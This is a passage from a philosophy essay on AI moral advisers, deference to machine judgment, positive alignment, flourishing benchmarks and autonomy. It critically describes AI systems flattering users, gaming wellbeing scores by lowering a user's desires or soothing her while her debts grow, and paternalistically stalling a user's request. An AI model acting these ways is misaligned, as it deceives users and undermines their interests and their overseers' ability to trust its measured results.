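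The lawyer can't rank her principles either. The software would recommend teaching if she ranked useful work above income, but it might recommend staying in law if she ranked income first. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that surprising advice makes people reconsider their principles. A utilitarian advised to give half her income to charity, for example, might decide to give a third, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding and give it up. This is a sensible way to reason, but her feeling that half is too much is the kind of intuition the adviser was supposed to correct. If she overrules the adviser whenever its advice feels wrong, she keeps her biases, but if she never does, she is deferring to software that works from principles she may have entered hastily.

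Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that later versions of the adviser would move people towards more objective moral codes and might even act as a "persuader". This fits less well with their claim that the adviser leaves people's values up to them, though it is consistent with their view that relativism is false.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is a far more ambitious proposal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a small AI research organisation, wanted to specify a goal for a superintelligence that would act for all of humanity. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this better-informed wish Fred's *volition*.

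To extrapolate someone's volition, the AI would model her mind and predict what she would want after four changes:

- She knows more.
- She thinks faster, or for longer.
- She is more the person she wishes she were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others. If he really hates Steve, and believes that hatred never justifies killing, then killing Steve is no part of his volition.
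- She has grown up further in the company of other people, since someone who made all her decisions alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.

The AI would do this for everyone alive and look for coherence, which means strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions without strong disagreement from the rest. Wishes count for less if they are self-contradictory or hard to predict, so a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant idealised selves might value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. That could justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not urging everyone to fill their lives with them.

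People's idealised wishes may not converge. Where humanity's course depends on choices it has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait. If the wishes as a whole are too chaotic to extrapolate, it must suspend the work, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely". Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of this while writing, and by the end he thought it might be better to let humanity later choose detailed rules for weighing wishes, because a compromise that the programmers built in at the start would be hard to remove.

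Convergence might also do harm. Yudkowsky concedes that 80 per cent of people, even after idealisation, might agree on rules that harm the other 20 per cent. He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting design, because he says he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong and he doesn't think programmers should decide such things for everyone else. This is admirably modest, but it leaves the minority with no guarantee beyond a final human check before the system starts.

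Yudkowsky expected coherent extrapolated volition to set a few background rules for the world and leave individual lives alone, so it would not advise the lawyer. He thought it would hurt people if it argued with them or showed them its reasoning. An adviser could still use the method to extrapolate one person's wishes. Between friends, Yudkowsky would forbid going beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend must accept that, because humans are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in one another's lives "for their own good". A benevolent superintelligence would have neither fault, and Yudkowsky says different precautions apply to it. But the objection from desire theory still applies, because a wish that the lawyer would form only after fifty more years of reflection is not one she has now.

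### Whether to take another's word on right and wrong

Even if a machine's moral judgment is better than a person's, many philosophers think there is something wrong with simply adopting it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. People don't usually mind depending on a map app, but forming moral beliefs by typing in a query seems worse. Howell thinks it would seem worse even if there were objective moral truths and the app reported them accurately.

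Howell sorts such cases by what the person is taking on trust. She may accept someone's word about facts, such as how much animals suffer, and then draw her own moral conclusion. This seems harmless. She may instead ask a priest to apply values she already holds. If her parents ask whether they were good parents, and they weren't, she has to weigh honesty against honouring them, and the priest may have more practice at that. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, and more so if she doesn't know which values went into the answer. He is most troubled when she adopts an entirely new value because the priest holds it. The artificial moral advisor mainly supplies facts and applies the user's own values, so on Howell's view it avoids this worst kind of deference, which would occur if an AI taught the lawyer to put patience above ambition on its word alone.

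One explanation of what is wrong comes from the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills, who defended it in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Someone who takes a moral claim on trust may know that it is true without understanding why. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes this understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands why a remark was unkind can:

- follow someone else's explanation of why it was unkind;
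- explain it in her own words;
- work out from the reasons that it was unkind;
- do the same for similar but not identical remarks;
- give the right reason once she knows that the remark was unkind;
- give the right reason for similar remarks too.

Moral understanding takes practice, like riding a bicycle, and nobody can teach it in a sentence. Hills thinks it matters partly because it helps people judge new cases, and partly because an action has moral worth only if it is right and the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives correct change because somebody told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he has not responded to the reasons that make honesty right.

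David Enoch argues in *A defense of moral deference* (2014) that, other things being equal, everyone has a moral duty to minimize the risk of doing wrong. If an expert is less likely to be mistaken than you are, following the expert is sometimes admirable and even obligatory. Insisting on your own judgment may harm other people. Suppose the lawyer must decide whether to move her elderly mother into a care home. If she decided wrongly, her moral understanding would do her mother little good.

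Enoch agrees that moral deference feels suspicious, and he attributes this to the absence of the emotions that usually accompany moral judgment. Roughly, compassion is a response to a particular person's pain, and someone who has learned only that an act is wrong doesn't know of any such pain. He also notes that people are uneasy about any opaque evidence in morality, such as a reliable signal that an act is wrong with no indication why. An AI whose reasoning nobody can follow would provide this sort of evidence.

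In practice, Hills and Enoch are closer than they first appear. Hills compares deference with drinking. A temperate person has one glass of wine and stops, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to imitate her. Likewise, Hills accepts that some people do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, and then do it. She concludes that deference falls short of an ideal but is sometimes acceptable. In a related objection to her view, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) argues that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad, and that a person wouldn't necessarily understand more by ignoring reliable testimony. Enoch's argument seems stronger for a single serious decision made with a proven adviser.

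But his reasoning also applies to every later decision. If the adviser always errs less than the lawyer, she always has this reason to defer, so she could follow his reasoning faultlessly and never acquire the abilities that Hills describes.

Howell objects that deference can fall short of good character. A virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together, but someone who learns from an app that she should help the needy may feel no desire to help them. Hills replies that people can be just as unmoved by their own moral intuitions, and that a true belief taken on trust may be a first step towards the right feelings and motives. A superintelligence could help with the later steps. If it taught well enough, the lawyer could come to understand much of its advice for herself, and she would no longer be deferring on those points. Some philosophers would have the machine ask questions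 instead of answering them. But the lawyer understood only half the reasons for leaving the firm, and a much wiser adviser will often have reasons that she can't follow at all.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers an explanation more favourable to the machine. People may distrust moral deference because they distrust deferring to a peer, someone no better placed than they are to get the answer right, and most of us doubt that our neighbours are moral experts. If that fully explains the distrust, it should fade when the adviser is plainly wiser. But Howell designed his example to remove doubts about the adviser's expertise, and many readers still feel some discomfort.

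### How a less wise person could check

The lawyer needs some reason to believe that the AI is wiser about how to live. Howell sees a difficulty with the obvious evidence, the AI's record. She can tell whether its past moral judgments were right only if she can recognise the right answers, and if she can do that, she hardly needs the AI.

He doesn't think this is decisive. If she judges well on some matters, such as honesty at work, she can test the adviser on those and then trust it where she is less sure. She can also rely on other people's reports, as we do with scientists whose papers we can't assess. And we already ask strangers for directions without checking their credentials. No one can demand proof of reliability from every source, because each proof would come from another source that needed its own.

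You can soon tell whether a stranger's directions are right, however, because you either reach the station or you don't. The lawyer could test the AI's factual predictions in the same way. It could predict how many hours she will work in her first year of teaching and how often she will dread Sunday nights, and after a few dozen predictions she would have a useful record of its accuracy. She could also give it old dilemmas whose outcomes she knows and it doesn't, and check whether it treats similar cases alike. But an adviser might forecast her feelings perfectly and still give them too much weight, and she couldn't detect that mistake from its forecasts, however many were correct.

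Giubilini and Savulescu think it is an advantage that their adviser is external to the user, because she can inspect it more easily than her own character. But they admit that she would assess its answers by the same moral criteria she gave it, so her assessment can reveal inconsistency but can't show that the criteria were good.

Yudkowsky's rule is to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the extrapolated future before the AI acts and answer only yes or no. He also explains why the judge might get it wrong. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended, but most abolitionists of the time would have recoiled at marriages between black and white people. If values improve, some of the improvements will disgust us, so the lawyer can't treat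 her own disgust as proof that the AI is wrong. But it would be reckless to ignore it, since a terrible recommendation would disgust her too.

She can therefore check the AI well on facts, fairly well on how it applies her values, and badly on new values. She has a second reason to be most cautious about new values, because Howell's worries about deference increase in the same order.

### Choosing a life and choosing a treatment

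Medicine is a favourable case for deference. Thousands of patients have had the same operation, the results appear within months, and patient and surgeon agree on what would count as success. The lawyer has only one career to change, and ten years of teaching may alter what she thinks a successful life is. Even if she is content at 56, that won't prove the advice was good by the standards she had at 46.

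The difference is one of degree. A cancer patient choosing between eighteen months with harsh treatment and nine fairly comfortable months must also decide what matters to her, and the lawyer's decision also involves many ordinary facts about pensions, mortgages and how fourteen-year-olds behave. In both cases, deference seems reasonable on factual questions but doubtful on how much those facts should count. Decisions about how to live involve more questions of the second kind.

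Howell also distinguishes deferring in action from deferring in belief, which may help the lawyer. He might wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming an opinion on whether it suits him. She could likewise teach for a term because the AI suggests it, while keeping an open mind about whether teaching is right for her. This works for experiments she can undo, but less well for marriage or having children, where holding back her own judgment would spoil what she was trying out.

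### When everyone follows the same adviser

Even if each person gains by deferring, a group can lose. As a purely arithmetical example, suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, because individual errors mostly cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the reasoning behind this in 1785.

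Now an adviser arrives who is right 90 per cent of the time, and all 101 people follow it. Each person's accuracy rises from 60 per cent to 90, so each has a good reason to follow. But they now all make the same mistakes, so the majority goes from being wrong on about one question in fifty to being wrong on one in ten. The group may not notice, since nobody is left to disagree. Even if only 20 people follow the adviser and the other 81 judge for themselves, the majority is right only about 93 per cent of the time. Experiments are needed to show how often people actually follow AI advice.

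The result depends on assumptions that often fail:

- **Independence.** If the 101 people take their opinions from five newspapers in roughly equal numbers, and each paper is independently right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 68 per cent of the time. They would do much better to follow the adviser.
- **Competence.** If each person is right only 40 per cent of the time, as might happen when a prejudice is widespread, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.
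- **The adviser's accuracy.** An adviser that was right more than about 98 per cent of the time would beat the independent majority. A superintelligence might manage that on questions of fact.
- **A shared question with a correct answer.** Nobody puts the lawyer's career to a vote. If 101 people each ask about their own careers, following the adviser simply gives more of them the right answer.

A shared error can still do harm in private decisions. If the AI slightly undervalues manual crafts, it will steer all 101 people away from building boats, and there will be no contented boatbuilder whose example might show that the AI was wrong.

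The group can combine its own judgment with the adviser's. If all 101 people decide first, and the adviser's answer then counts as five extra votes, the majority is right nearly 99 per cent of the time, provided that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Five votes is roughly the right weight for an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time when each person is right 60 per cent of the time. To choose the weight, the group has to know how accurate the adviser is, and nobody can measure that on questions about how to live.

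## The case for AI built to support flourishing people define for themselves

The lawyer would find an AI's errors about values the hardest to catch, and one way to limit them is to let her decide the values. The artificial moral advisor did that, but it only answered questions. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to actively help people flourish over months and years, while people decide for themselves what flourishing means. They call this positive alignment, and define it as AI that stays safe and cooperative and also supports human and ecological flourishing, in ways that users choose, that suit their circumstances, and that many institutions oversee. Unlike Yudkowsky's proposal, theirs doesn't assume that people's idealised wishes would converge.

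### Avoiding harm and aiming at good

Most alignment research so far is what they call negative alignment, which tries to stop AI from doing harm. It has had real success. According to figures they cite, early language models refused almost no harmful requests, and more recent ones refuse over 97 per cent. But a model can obey every prohibition and still be bad at helping someone live well. It can praise the lawyer's weak lesson plans, or give her a quick answer when she needs to understand something. Training can make this worse, because developers often reward the answers people prefer, and people often prefer flattery to the truth.

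Laukkonen and colleagues compare this with the history of psychology. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists concentrated on disorders, and many began to study wellbeing, purpose and character only later. Some of that later work also reduced psychiatric symptoms. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that an AI system that aims at something good might similarly fail less often.

Proponents of positive alignment picture a system's possible behaviour as a landscape with a ball rolling over it. The valleys where the ball tends to end up are called attractors. Some valleys are failures, such as flattery, manipulation or confidently making things up, and safety rules are ridges that keep the ball out of them. But the ball can still come to rest anywhere on the plain beyond the ridges, where behaviour is safe but not necessarily helpful. Positive alignment would add valleys for honest and useful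 help, so that the ball rolled towards them and developers didn't need a new ridge for every failure.

Laukkonen and colleagues use the landscape only as an illustration and neither measure it nor derive anything from it. The parallel with psychology is also only suggestive, since a patient becoming more hopeful has little in common with a model being trained on different data. But the central claim is testable. Developers could train one copy of a model to avoid flattery and another to care about users' long-term growth, with no mention of flattery in the second copy's training, and see which flatters less in situations that neither training covered.

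### Scaffolded autonomy over a school year

When the lawyer starts her teacher training in September, she tells the AI that she wants to finish the year and expects to be tempted to give up. In November, a class of fourteen-year-olds ruins three lessons in a row, and she asks the AI to write her letter of withdrawal. Under scaffolded autonomy, which is modelled on professionals who leave the final choice to the client, the AI would remind her of what she said in September, ask what had changed, and write the letter if she still wanted it. A system built only to please would write it without asking, while a paternalistic one would refuse or stall until her mood passed.

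This works well if her wish in November is an impulse and her wish in September was a considered judgment. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on that distinction, and they want models to resist, when necessary, short-term preferences that conflict with the user's stated long-term goals. But she had never taught a lesson in September, and by November she has taught forty. Her wish to leave may be the better informed of the two, in which case the AI would be holding her to a plan she made in ignorance. Her stated goals aren't enough for the AI to tell whether she is having a bad week or has learned that teaching isn't right for her. It also needs some view of what is good for her. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when an AI may resist a person's stated wishes for the sake of her flourishing, and leave the question open.

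They are clearer about learning. A good system helps someone complete a task while she builds the skill to do it alone, or at least to check it expertly. In September the AI might draft lessons with a teacher, and by Easter she would plan them herself and the AI would comment afterwards. If she still can't plan a lesson alone in June, she has been relying on the AI instead of learning. The school could test this by taking the AI away for a week. Companies may be slower to run that test, since a firm that charges by use earns more when people keep depending on its product.

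### How developers might build it

Laukkonen and colleagues have suggestions for each stage of training a language model. To prepare a model for the November conversation, developers would first decide what counts as a good reply and write tests for it. Then they would choose the training text. Current filters mostly remove toxic material. Laukkonen and colleagues would also add more text that sets a good example, which might include conversations in which a mentor helps someone through a crisis. They want writing about ethics from many cultures, so that the model doesn't simply absorb "the median view of AI researchers in San Francisco". Where such text is scarce, developers could generate it.

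This would begin in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The paper cites studies suggesting that much of a model's moral reasoning and truthfulness takes shape there. In post-training, when developers reward good answers, they would score traits such as honesty and helpfulness separately rather than merging them into one number. They would also teach the model when to disagree with the lawyer, defer to her or step back. This requires records of conversations that last for months, since a single exchange can't show whether encouraging her in November was wise. After release, the model would need a memory that kept her September goal and gave it more weight than a passing impulse.

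Researchers have demonstrated parts of this programme. In one of the clearest cases, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited a demographically representative group of a thousand people to draft principles for a model's behaviour, then trained a model on them. It showed less bias on several social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests. But less bias doesn't establish that users flourish, and nobody seems to have trained a model on the whole programme and shown that its users live better. Laukkonen and colleagues report no experiments of their own, and they say their methods mostly suit today's kinds of model, so a superintelligence built differently might need others.

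### The Harvard considerations and a companion chatbot

*Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026) offers questions that developers and users can ask about existing products. Tyler VanderWeele is an epidemiologist who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He and Teubner count a person's community and surroundings as part of her flourishing. They worry most that AI mostly provides means to other things while threatening goods that matter in themselves, such as friendship and reasoning.

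Suppose the lawyer is lonely in the town where she trains and downloads a companion app. Its character, Sam, asks about her day and says it has missed her. When she mentions that her sister hasn't rung for a month, Sam could suggest that she ring her sister, or say that it will always be there for her. VanderWeele and Teubner would first ask which it does. They want AI to send people back to friends, teachers, counsellors and clergy more often than it does now.

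Next they would look at the design. They sort products into those that help or do no harm, such as travel planners; those that help only up to a point, such as programs with which autistic children practise conversation; and those that probably do harm, which include social and romantic chatbots. These chatbots take up time that users could spend meeting people, and lead them to expect more sympathy than any friend could give. They also affect people who never use them, such as the lawyer's sister, who has one person fewer to talk to if the lawyer talks to Sam every night.

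Their third question is about the lawyer's own use of the app and what else she might have done with the hour. Sam itself could ask her this after thirty minutes, but firms have a financial reason to keep people talking. The fourth is about knowledge, so if Sam tells her that her mentor dislikes her, she should ask what evidence it has. The last is what sort of person she is becoming. She might, for example, be losing the patience to listen when a friend is being dull.

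VanderWeele and Teubner conclude that developers should discontinue most or all relational chatbots and that users should give them up. They acknowledge that a chatbot may relieve loneliness for a while, and they ask for trials of its longer-term effects, so their recommendation goes further than the evidence. It is also hard to reconcile with letting people define flourishing for themselves. A housebound widower may value human company more than anything and have none. If he would rather talk to a chatbot than to no one, an AI that followed his goals would let him, and might also look for a neighbour who would visit.

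A superintelligence should invent fewer facts, so some of their concerns would matter less. Other concerns would matter more, because people would find it harder to leave a wittier and more perceptive Sam to spend time with a dull friend.

### Twelve questions about a life

Researchers need a measure of flourishing to find out whether an AI helps or harms people in these ways. VanderWeele's has six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. He chose the first five because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake. Financial security is a means of keeping the others. A short questionnaire has two questions on each domain. For character, people rate how far they act to promote good in all circumstances and how far they can give up some happiness now for greater happiness later.

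The Global Flourishing Study, a collaboration between Harvard, Baylor University, the polling company Gallup and the Center for Open Science, uses this approach. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the study as a $43.4 million project that follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries. On average across those countries, life satisfaction and happiness are higher among people who are older, married, retired or more educated, and among those who attend religious services more than once a week. These are associations, and happy people may find it easier to marry or to get to a service, so an AI could not tell from them whether attending services would make the lawyer happier.

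VanderWeele's domains don't include autonomy, but the psychologist Carol Ryff's six components of psychological wellbeing do, alongside purpose, personal growth and good relationships. The difference matters a great deal if an AI is given one of these lists as its objective, though hardly at all in a survey, where nobody is trying to change the answers. An AI scored on VanderWeele's list could take over the lawyer's decisions and lose points only if this affected one of the listed domains, for example by making her less happy or harming her character.

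### A benchmark for flourishing

Hilliard and colleagues adapted VanderWeele's domains to test AI models. They added a seventh, Faith and Spirituality, and assembled 1,229 questions. Each model gets three scores in every dimension:

- The objective score is the share of correct answers to questions with a fixed answer, such as those in a personal finance quiz.
- The subjective score shows how well the model's written advice meets criteria for that dimension, for example whether the advice is something the user can act on. Other language models, playing the part of experts, do the marking.
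- The tangential score covers advice on other subjects. If a reply about retirement savings suggests talking to one's family, a judge may also mark it for Relationships.

They combine the three with a geometric mean, and then combine the seven dimensions in the same way. The geometric mean of seven numbers is the seventh root of their product. Suppose a model scores 90 in six dimensions and 30 in the other. The arithmetic mean is 81.4, but the geometric mean is only 76.9, because uneven scores lower it. A zero in any dimension would make the overall score zero.

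None of the 28 models in the first round came near 90, the target that Hilliard and colleagues set and admit is somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's o3 did best with 72, scoring 88 for Finances and 43 for Faith. The choice of dimensions affected its total more than the choice of mean. Leaving out Faith would have raised the total to 78, while using the arithmetic mean of all seven scores instead of the geometric mean would have raised it only to about 73.

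o3's problem with Faith was not ignorance. It answered 74 per cent of the factual questions about religion correctly. But its written advice on faith scored 43, and its advice on other subjects scored only 25 when a judge marked it for Faith. It lost most, in other words, for how it handled faith while talking about something else.

Other results suggest that some of the questions don't measure what they seem to. The objective part of Character comes from an older multiple-choice test of moral scenarios, with four options per question. GPT-4o mini got 6 per cent of these right, probably because of the test's format, while guessing would give 25 per cent. Its written advice on character scored 85, though GPT-4o mini was also one of the judges.

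The company Gloo, which directed the research, has since tested newer models and added a second set of criteria based on a Christian worldview. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) compares five models tested in both December 2025 and June 2026. In June they scored between 78 and 84 on the general criteria and between 61 and 70 on the Christian ones, with each model scoring 14 to 18 points lower on the latter. Two of the five lost four points on the general criteria between the two rounds, so small differences mean little. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* gives the June results for 36 models on the Christian version. None scored above 78, and the average for Faith was 50. These figures may not be comparable with o3's 72, because the questions and judges may have changed.

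The benchmark measures the quality of a model's answers, but not whether they improve users' lives. Someone can read excellent advice about sleep and still sleep badly. Laukkonen and colleagues make a similar criticism and want studies that follow people over time to see whether their moods, skills and independence improve.

The marking scheme also raises a difficulty about autonomy, because a reply that defers or doesn't answer gets the lowest mark, just as a harmful one does. If the lawyer asked whether to leave her firm and the model told her that only she could decide, the reply might get that mark. Often that would be fair, because such replies can be lazy. But Hilliard and colleagues don't test whether a model refers questions to a human expert when it should, and VanderWeele and Teubner want AI to send people back to one another far more often.

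### Return on Flourishing

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose to measure what happens to people after an organisation adopts AI. Their Return on Flourishing adapts the idea of return on investment:

Return on Flourishing = change in flourishing ÷ resources invested

The change should be relative to what would have happened without the AI. Flourishing is a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, with weights that add up to one.

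A weighted sum lets gains in one area hide losses in another. Suppose a firm's workers start at 60 in all six areas and each area has the same weight. The AI raises financial wellbeing by 18 points and physical wellbeing by 12, while relational wellbeing falls by 18. Total flourishing rises by two points, so the return is positive, although the workers now have much worse relationships. Ruan and colleagues therefore say that an organisation should normally go ahead only if five conditions hold:

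- the total return is positive;
- no important dimension falls below a minimum that those involved agreed beforehand;
- no group that the change substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss;
- the result survives other reasonable weights, measures and time spans;
- no feasible alternative does better.

In the example, relational wellbeing drops from 60 to 42. The plan fails the second condition if the minimum is 50 but passes if it is 40, so the result can depend on who sets the minimum. Ruan and colleagues want workers and other affected people to help set it.

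Ruan and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary company that brings AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers report less autonomy, less financial security and less meaning in their work. By ordinary business measures, this would be a success. Under the framework's rules, the company would have to redesign the scheme, perhaps by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains, and then test it again. This is a sensible way to manage a change at work, and it would catch harms that productivity figures miss. But nobody has tried it in a real company, and Ruan and colleagues say the framework still needs testing and validation.

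Another problem is that dividing by cost can favour cheap projects with very small benefits. A reminder app that costs £1 per worker and raises flourishing by a tenth of a point has five times the return of a retraining scheme that costs £1,000 per worker and raises it by 20 points. A company that ranked projects by return would choose the app, even though its workers would hardly notice the benefit. The fifth condition might favour the retraining scheme, but only if "better" means a larger gain rather than a higher ratio of gain to cost.

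Two of Ruan and colleagues' positions also seem to be in tension. They warn against treating the return as a single number for a machine to maximise, but propose building flourishing into AI systems' objectives, with a weight that grows as material abundance increases.

### When a wellbeing score becomes the target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, exam results partly reflect how much pupils have learned, but they become less reliable once a school's funding depends on them and teachers spend the spring on exam technique.

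A wellbeing score could fail in the same way. One of VanderWeele's questions is whether your relationships are as satisfying as you would want them to be. An AI could raise the lawyer's score by helping her make friends, or by persuading her to want less from her relationships. Another question is about worry over monthly expenses, and an AI could improve her answer by soothing her while her debts grew. In both cases she would truthfully report higher wellbeing. The AI would be acting like Parfit's drug, except that it would reduce her desires instead of creating new ones.

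Replacing questionnaires with records of behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Ruan and colleagues suggest divorce rates and birth rates as useful indicators of relational wellbeing, but an AI rewarded for lower divorce rates would have a reason to talk a woman out of leaving a violent husband. They do recognise that some other indicators are ambiguous. For instance, more use of mental-health services may mean that people are getting worse or that help is easier to find.

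A score can mislead even when nobody cheats. Suppose a company tests a thousand conversation styles that are all equally good for users, and chance alone moves each style's average score by about two points (one standard deviation). The highest-scoring style will look about six and a half points better than average. The company will adopt that style and announce an improvement, but the improvement will disappear when somebody measures again.

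The benchmark's geometric mean also gives developers an incentive to raise a model's lowest score. For the model with six scores of 90 and one of 30, ten more points in the weakest dimension raise the total by about 3.2, while ten more in a strong one raise it by only 1.2. Because Faith is usually the weakest dimension, a developer who wanted a higher ranking would have reason to put more religion into the model's advice, including its advice about money. A religious user might welcome that, but others would get religious advice because of how the benchmark averages its scores.

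Researchers can reduce these risks by using several measures, keeping some of them out of training, and asking people who know the users whether anything has changed. The risks grow with the system's power, because a superintelligence pursuing a score could find ways to raise it that no committee had thought of. A benevolent superintelligence would care about the lawyer's life instead of pursuing the score. People would use the score to check on the AI, but they could no longer assume the score was reliable if the AI knew what was in it.

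### Whose idea of flourishing

The main objection to positive alignment is that developers will build in their own values in the name of flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues raise this objection themselves, warning of systems that contain hidden beliefs about the good life and push users towards a narrow set of values, with benevolence as the justification. This influence would be harder to recognise than advertising, which has an obvious commercial motive.

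The benchmark's history shows how its designers' values shaped what it measures. VanderWeele treated religious community, like family and work, as a pathway to flourishing rather than one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues made faith a component after research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Gloo builds data and AI tools for faith-based organisations, as Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026) explains. VanderWeele discloses consulting fees from Gloo, and Harvard shares in revenue from a licence agreement with the company. None of this makes the benchmark wrong, and many believers would find a list without faith absurdly incomplete. But six points of o3's result depended on the decision to include faith.

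Gloo's *Flourishing AI Insights Report*, from December 2025, makes the opposite complaint, that leading models already default to a secular and pluralistic outlook which many communities do not share. This complaint also has some merit. If the lawyer tells an AI that she misses her father, a reply that never mentions God may suit her but leave out what a devout person would most want to hear.

Laukkonen and colleagues reply that no system is neutral, and that safety training also builds in hidden values. A typical model refuses to explain how to build a bomb but may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, although many people think factory farming is a grave wrong. I agree that no system is neutral, but it doesn't follow that developers may as well add more values. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help build bombs, but people disagree deeply about whether a good life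 needs ambition, children or prayer. A system that aims at flourishing therefore takes sides more often than one that only avoids harm.

Laukkonen and colleagues' better reply is that no single body should choose. They accept that a handful of scientists now make most of these decisions. Several of the team work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, though they write in a personal capacity. Under their proposal, developers would publish the principles behind each model and record every change. Communities and professions would write their own versions, which others could copy, alter or abandon. Parents might buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity. Governments would set broad goals and license private regulators to check the results. The team think central control might work for safety but could not work for positive alignment, because knowledge of what makes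 a life good is spread among millions of people. They contrast their proposal with China, where the law requires generative AI to follow "core socialist values".

Little of this exists yet, and experience so far is mixed. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its published rules for model behaviour where the public disagreed with them. It rejected other requests, including custom political content and erotica, because of the risks. It may have been right to, but the company still made the final decision. Laukkonen and colleagues cite evidence that standard alignment training makes models' answers less varied and less like the spread of opinion among people.

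Even a good market in values would leave most users with the default settings, since few people change them. It would also force a choice between serving individuals and serving their communities. When parents buy the homeschooling package, a fifteen-year-old who has begun to doubt her family's religion gets an AI that supports flourishing as her parents define it. Laukkonen and colleagues want communities to be able to leave a system that doesn't suit them, but she can't leave until she is older. I would want every package to let her ask questions her parents would rather she didn't, though some parents would refuse to buy such a package.

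The objection has least force for the lawyer, who is an adult and can write her own settings. In her first year she asks the AI to help her become a good teacher, and it often praises patience. In her second year she reviews her goals and puts patience at the top. Nobody imposed this on her. She may have learned it from teaching, or she may have absorbed the developers' view of teaching over a year of friendly conversations with the AI. She could write her goals down before she first uses the AI, and revise them each year after a month without it. When the new list differed from the previous one, she would still have to work out whether she had grown or had only been agreeing with the AI.

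## The case that guidance weakens autonomy even when it is well meant

Suppose the AI passes every check the lawyer can devise. It doesn't flatter her, it works towards goals she wrote down before she first used it, and after five years of taking its advice she is a good teacher with close friends. One could still object that she has hardly made a decision in that time. On this view, working out how to live is part of living well, so she loses something when an adviser does it for her, even if its advice is right.

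### Mill and Raz

The classic source for this argument is the chapter on individuality in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill criticizes conformity to custom, though he accepts that customs deserve some deference because they record what earlier people learned. The experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misread it, and a sound custom may not suit a particular person. Even a sound and suitable custom does nothing to develop someone's mind if she follows it merely because it is the custom.

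Mill's first two worries are much weaker when the advice comes from a superintelligence instead of custom. The AI would draw on far more lives than any tradition records, and it would fit its advice to the lawyer. His last point is as strong as ever, because he holds that people exercise their judgment "only in making a choice", and that judgment, like a muscle, improves only with use. Someone who plans her own life has to observe, foresee, gather information, decide, and then stick to her decision, while someone who lets others plan it needs only to imitate.

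Mill seems to be making two claims. The first is that practice makes people better at choosing. That matters less if the AI is always available and nearly always right, just as few people suffer today because they can't navigate by the stars. The second is that using one's judgment is good in itself, and the argument needs this claim when the adviser is wise and benevolent. To support it, Mill imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect people of his day for them. He is surely right, but the lawyer differs from these machines because she still loves her friends and enjoys her work. The example therefore doesn't show how much of a person's worth lies in making decisions, and a hedonist would say that none of it does.

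In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz based his account of autonomy on authorship instead. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains that Raz's autonomous person is "part author of his own life", which he shapes through successive decisions. Autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. A man stuck in a pit with only trivial choices lacks adequate options, as does a hounded woman who can think only of staying alive. The lawyer meets all these conditions. But Raz thinks the capacity for autonomy is valuable only because exercising it is valuable, so she gains little from options she never weighs.

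Raz's argument, unlike Mill's, doesn't depend on anyone's judgment getting weaker. The lawyer could keep all of her judgment and still be living a life that the AI had planned. For Raz it also matters why she has her options. If a recession closed her firm, she would lose an option, but nobody would have invaded her autonomy. If the AI quietly drove away the firm's clients so that she would become a teacher, it would invade her autonomy, even though she would face the same choices.

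Raz holds that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good, so a benevolent AI could keep evil options away from people without taking anything important from them. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that this is too strong, and Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people may need access to immoral options to have an adequate range. The dispute hardly affects the lawyer, since tax law, teaching and boatbuilding are all decent ways to live.

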